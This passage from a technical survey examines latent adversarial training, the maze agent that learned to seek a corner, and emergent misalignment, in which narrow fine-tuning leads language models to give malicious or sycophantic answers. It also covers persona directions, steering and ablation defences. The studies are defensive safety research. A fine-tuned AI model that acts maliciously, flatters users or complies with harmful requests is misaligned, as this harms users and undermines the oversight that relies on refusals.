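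ReFAT perturbs activations along a direction that jailbreaks are known to share. On Llama-3-8B, it did better than LAT against PAIR but worse against GCG. If a perturbation's resemblance to jailbreaks determined how well training on it protects a model, ReFAT should have beaten LAT against text attacks generally.

A direct test would measure how successful jailbreaks shift activations, then train two models against different adversaries. One adversary could perturb activations only along the measured shifts, and the other only at right angles to them. Both would initially raise the loss by the same amount. If the two models then resisted new jailbreaks equally well and refused harmless requests at similar rates, the training's success would not depend on its perturbations resembling the shifts that jailbreaks cause.

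## Misgeneralization: shifts along features the model already uses

A backdoor responds to a trigger and a jailbreak relies on attack text, so researchers can compare a failing input with a normal one. Misgeneralization involves no such addition. The input and its activations are ordinary, and the model fails without any perturbation because its later layers act on the wrong feature. Latent adversarial training would have to expose the failure beforehand by perturbing the activations of training inputs on which the model behaves well.

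### A changed input and changed weights

Misgeneralization can arise in two ways. A model with fixed weights can receive an input that has only one of two features that always occurred together in training. Fine-tuning can also change the weights so that a behaviour appears on inputs far beyond the kind it was trained on.

An activation perturbation can imitate the first case exactly, by replacing the activations of a training input with those of the new one.

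In the second case, fine-tuning changes the layers up to the perturbation from f to f′ and the remaining layers from g to g′. Adding the perturbation f′(x) − f(x) to the original model reproduces the fine-tuned model's activation, but the original later layers still process it, so the output is g(f′(x)) instead of the fine-tuned model's g′(f′(x)). The two outputs are guaranteed to match only if fine-tuning left the later layers unchanged. Perturbing the final activation avoids this problem, but a perturbation there can produce almost any output, so matching the fine-tuned model's output reveals little about what fine-tuning changed.

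Very simple weight changes are an exception. A rank-1 adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + baᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For an input z, the matrix's output then changes by

(aᵀz) b

If W writes to the residual stream, the adapter is equivalent to a perturbation along the fixed direction b whose size depends on the token. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many matrices at once, and a single vector can only approximate the combined effect.

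### An agent that learned to go to a corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the first case in an agent that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. The agent is a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters, not a transformer. During training, the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 region at the top right, so an agent that sought the cheese and one that sought the corner would have earned about the same reward.

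When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent had learned both goals. In 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Its choice depended partly on the layout of the maze, since three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted that choice with 82.4% accuracy.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues found 11 grids that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these grids with values from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move at the fork changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

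They could also redirect the agent by hand. Setting one of the 32,768 numbers to 5.5 often sent the agent to the corresponding place in the maze. Setting one number to 1.0 in each of the 11 grids worked slightly better. If these numbers start near zero, the second edit is smaller under both norms, with an L2 length of 3.3 and an L-infinity norm of 1.0, compared with 5.5 on both for the first.

The researchers then built a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, with the agent at its starting square. Subtracting this vector at the starting square produces exactly the activations for the maze without cheese, so the perturbed state is reachable. At other squares the match is only approximate, but the subtraction still made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a second vector, based on a maze altered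 to extend further up at the top right, made the agent more likely to head for that corner. Applying both edits produced both effects.

Adding the cheese vector instead of subtracting it didn't make the agent seek the cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector instead of adding it didn't make the agent avoid the corner. An L2 ball contains −δ whenever it contains δ, but the two can have very different effects.

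### A change as large as the feature's normal variation

These experiments suggest a natural stand-in for misgeneralization in LAT. The adversary takes an activation from training and gives the misleading feature the value it has on some other ordinary input, leaving everything else alone. If u is the feature's direction, with length 1, and a = uᵀh is its current value, changing it to a′ takes

δ = (a′ − a) u, with length |a′ − a|

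If the feature's values have standard deviation σ across ordinary inputs, the root-mean-square difference between its values on two randomly chosen inputs is √2σ. An L2 ball of radius ε therefore contains a typical change in the feature if ε is at least about 1.4σ.

Rare features need more. If a feature is either absent or present, with a gap G between the two values, and it is present on a fraction p of inputs, then

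σ = G √( p(1 − p) )

Switching the feature on takes 2σ if half of all inputs have it, but about 10σ if only 1% do. A developer who measures σ on the training data may also miss the variation that matters. In the maze agent's training, the cheese was never far from the corner, so activations would hardly have varied along a direction that encodes the distance between them.

Let s be the typical distance of an activation from the mean and v the share of the variance along u, so that σ = s√v. In the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, 240 directions account for half of the variance, an average of 0.21% each. If an activation has length 100 and s is 80, a typical change along a direction with this average share has length about 5.2, which is within a budget of ε = 6. A typical change along a direction with 1% of the variance has length 11.3, which exceeds this budget. An L2 budget of this size therefore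 contains typical changes in most single features, but not in the few that account for the most variance.

Even if the ball contains the right perturbation, the adversary may not search for it. In a training maze, for example, an adversary could raise the maze agent's loss by making the cheese appear to be somewhere else. To withstand this, the agent would have to rely less on the grids that track the cheese and more on the corner, which was always a good guide in training. LAT could therefore strengthen the wrong goal. Restricting the adversary to the misleading feature would prevent this, but only if the developer already knew which of the two features was misleading.

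Neither Casper and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on a model that had learned the wrong goal. In the closest experiment, LAT gave image classifiers almost no extra protection against backdoors triggered by a natural feature of the images instead of a pasted patch.

### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misbehaviour

Most evidence about the second case comes from emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

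*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features whose activity had risen most and tested each by adding its direction to the activations at a middle layer.

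The most effective feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers used the largest strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent, so they limited the perturbation by the model's behaviour rather than by a norm.

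They suggest that the model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers amplifies the ones who would give such answers. The toxic persona feature also activates strongly on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Changing the input or the weights can therefore shift activations along the same feature.

Two other papers suggest that the shift is concentrated in a few features and carries over to new prompts. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that fine-tuning four open models changed the activity of only 7% to 27% of autoencoder features, and that a small fraction of these accounted for most of the change. The amplified features involved jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning shifts activations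 in moderately to highly similar ways on training prompts and unrelated evaluation prompts. A single perturbation applied to all prompts, as in backdoor searches, could capture part of such a shift.

### Adding and removing the directions

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the relevant directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences between the two sets of activations gave four directions for each of four subjects. The subspaces spanned by these directions overlapped across subjects 657 times as much as random subspaces would.

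Adding these directions to the original model at increasing strengths raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. The share was 27.7% for a model fine-tuned on bad advice. A random vector of the same length had no effect at any strength.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt moved a direction between two versions of Qwen2.5-32B that shared only their pretraining. They also removed a fine-tuned model's own direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used a vector from the original model to steer a misaligned Llama-3.3-70B toward honesty in two ways.

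In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. For each version, they found the five attention heads that contributed most to its misalignment direction. Three of these heads were the same in all versions. They then replaced the five heads' outputs with those of the original model.

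| Study | Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | add directions to the original model | 0% → 45.4% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | transplant a direction | 2.8%, against about 1.1% for random directions |
| Drake and Eberstadt | remove the model's own direction | 21% → 10% |
| Nadaf | remove directions after fine-tuning | reduced by 36% |
| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* | steer toward honesty | 40.7% → 24.2% or 20.8% |
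| Haseeb and Tahir | restore five heads, medical advice | 38.9% → 22.9% |
| Haseeb and Tahir | restore five heads, financial advice | 50.7% → 12.5% |
| Haseeb and Tahir | restore five heads, sports advice | 41.7% → 11.1% |

The studies used different questions and graders, so only the changes within a row are comparable. Removing or counteracting a direction in a fine-tuned model left about half to two thirds of the misbehaviour in place. Restoring the attention heads reduced the misbehaviour more in two of the three models, perhaps because those heads also affect the output in ways the direction doesn't capture.

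A single direction also doesn't explain which kinds of misbehaviour a fine-tuned model shows. Wang and colleagues compared the models' rates of illegal advice, factual errors and other faults. The pattern of faults varied with the training data, and steering with a single feature never reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern. Steering with the toxic persona feature, for instance, increased illegal advice but not factual errors.

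### How far fine-tuning moves an activation

In Haseeb and Tahir's measurements at layer 23 of 36, fine-tuning raised the cosine similarity between the last prompt token's activation and the misalignment direction by an average of 0.073 to 0.087. This requires the activation to turn by an average of at least 4.2° to 5.0°. As a rough comparison, a norm budget of 10% of the activation's length allows a turn of 5.7°, which is enough for that minimum, but a budget of 6 around an activation of length 100 allows only 3.4°. The full turn may be much larger, because fine-tuning also moves activations in other directions.

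Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, measured a shift in absolute units. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 reasoning problems with no harmful content. Compliance with harmful requests nonetheless rose from 10% to 20% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13% to 25% in the 7-billion-parameter one. The researchers then computed the displacement along a direction ŝ that points from compliance to refusal:

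d = ŝᵀ( h(tuned) − h(base) )

In the larger model, d was negative in all five layers most relevant to safety and averaged −7.08. The displacement is at least as long as this component, so a ball with ε = 6 would not contain it wherever the component reached its average size. In the smaller model, the displacements were large but differed in sign between layers and averaged about zero. Compliance still rose almost as much, so the average displacement along one direction doesn't explain the rise in both models.

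After fine-tuning, a linear classifier could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy. But a second classifier, trained to predict from the activations whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. As in some jailbreaks, the model still represented the harm but no longer acted on it. Zhu and colleagues did not find the same loss of safety with preserved reasoning in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, or in the Gemma and Ministral models they tried.

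### Persona vectors and preventative steering

If fine-tuning works partly by shifting activations along a known direction, a developer can intervene on that direction during training. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. A language model writes pairs of prompts, one calling for a trait such as sycophancy and the other for its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations over the answers to each set of prompts.

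Subtracting the vector while the model runs reduces the trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, which can prevent the model from learning the trait. As a simplified example, suppose fitting the training data requires a value of 10 along the trait's direction. If the added vector supplies 6, training only has to supply 4, and the model is left with 4 once the vector is removed. If the developer instead subtracts 6 during fine-tuning, training has to supply 16, which makes the trait stronger.

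Drake and Eberstadt observed this second outcome. Steering away from the misalignment direction while training on bad medical advice raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24% to 50% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B. Random vectors caused no increase.

LAT also perturbs activations toward bad behaviour, but trains the model on good answers. In the same calculation, good answers require a value of 0 and the perturbation adds 6, so training has to subtract 6. Without the perturbation, the model would overshoot in the safe direction. LAT also trains on unperturbed benign prompts, which should limit this effect, but some overshoot could help explain why some models refuse harmless requests after LAT.

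*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested preventative steering on three models. Without steering, fine-tuning on sycophantic or hallucinated answers raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. The table shows the trait score at the highest steering strength, and how the success of harmful requests changed between no steering and that strength.

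| Model | Trait | Remaining trait | Success of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

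The hallucination vector affected refusal much more than hallucination. It seems that fine-tuning on hallucinated answers weakened refusal and that the vector counteracted this. MMLU scores and the coherence of answers hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the effect. Each result comes from a single training run, but the fall in harmful compliance is large in all three models. A perturbation along a vector named for one trait can evidently correspond to changes in quite different behaviour.

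### Removing directions during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach. The developer chooses directions that represent an unwanted concept and projects them out of every activation during fine-tuning, as in the experiments that removed the refusal direction. The projection erases anything the model writes along these directions, so fine-tuning can't use them to lower the loss. After training, the developer removes the projection. Drake and Eberstadt report that, in the original experiments, the method reduced emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

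Nadaf applied the same operation with the persona directions. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. However, the model also stopped learning the narrow task, and its score for giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to zero. Giving bad advice may itself express the reckless persona, so the method may not be able to separate the two.

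Applying the projection to the weight updates instead had no effect. With the projection, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without it. Fine-tuning could evidently produce the misaligned behaviour without updating the weights along the directions that carry it in the activations. Restricting the directions in which activations can be perturbed is therefore not equivalent to restricting how fine-tuning can change the weights.

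*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared concept ablation with preventative steering in nine set-ups, each with one trait the model should learn and one it should not. On average, preventative steering gave the better trade-off between the two traits, though the confidence intervals were wide.

A penalty can preserve more of the narrow task than removal does. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, chose 20 autoencoder features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and repair misalignment. For each feature that rises with misalignment, they added a penalty to the training loss:

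max( 0, z(tuned) − z(base) )²

where z is the feature's activity. Features that fall with misalignment have the mirror-image penalty. Unlike a ball, this constraint permits a change in one direction and penalizes the opposite change. It reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of harmful training data, while performance on the narrow tasks fell by only about 4%. Penalizing randomly chosen features did not work.

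When training continued for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned. Restoring the original model's activations at layer 20 for each generated token eliminated it again, so the signal still passed through that layer. Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched the layer again and found other features that could steer misalignment. Adding these to the penalty kept misalignment lower. A fixed list of directions can become incomplete as further training shifts activations along directions not on the list, which is one argument for a ball that covers every direction. But a ball large enough to include shifts of the required length also includes many shifts that no fine-tuning would cause.

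### Does the direction cause the behaviour?

These directions may only summarize the result of fine-tuning, since misaligned answers also differ from aligned ones in tone and content. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their direction may encode such differences. Successful steering doesn't fully rule this out, because it shows that a perturbation can produce the behaviour, but not that fine-tuning produces it the same way.

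*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a competing explanation in which safe behaviour in many domains depends on shared directions, and narrow fine-tuning weakens them. If so, adding a toxic persona could imitate the outcome without reproducing the cause. Drake and Eberstadt found signs of both processes in the same models. The models drifted far back toward their state before alignment training, but only the amplification of the persona direction was specific to misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt don't think this settles the question.

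Nadaf's design addresses part of the objection. Both readings used the same response text, so differences in wording can't explain the persona directions, and about 82% of the resulting subspace lay outside a comparable subspace for style. The directions also came from the model before harmful fine-tuning, so they can't merely reflect its effects. Removing them during training prevented the misalignment, which is evidence that they play a causal role. But performance on the narrow task also collapsed, which weakens this evidence, because the projection may have stopped the model from learning any bad advice.

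The role of the direction also depends on the training method. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned with low-rank adapters, but only 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning moved the instruction-tuned model's activations away from the persona direction. They suggest that a method with little capacity relies on the persona as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning can learn the narrow task directly.

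The best direction may also vary between inputs. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measured how much the contrast behind a concept changes direction from question to question. The more it varied, the less well a single averaged vector steered the model (correlation −0.46). In many cases a useful single direction still existed but was harder to find. If the direction of a misleading feature varies in this way, an adversary that fits a separate perturbation to each input has an advantage over one that uses a fixed vector, provided its search finds the feature.
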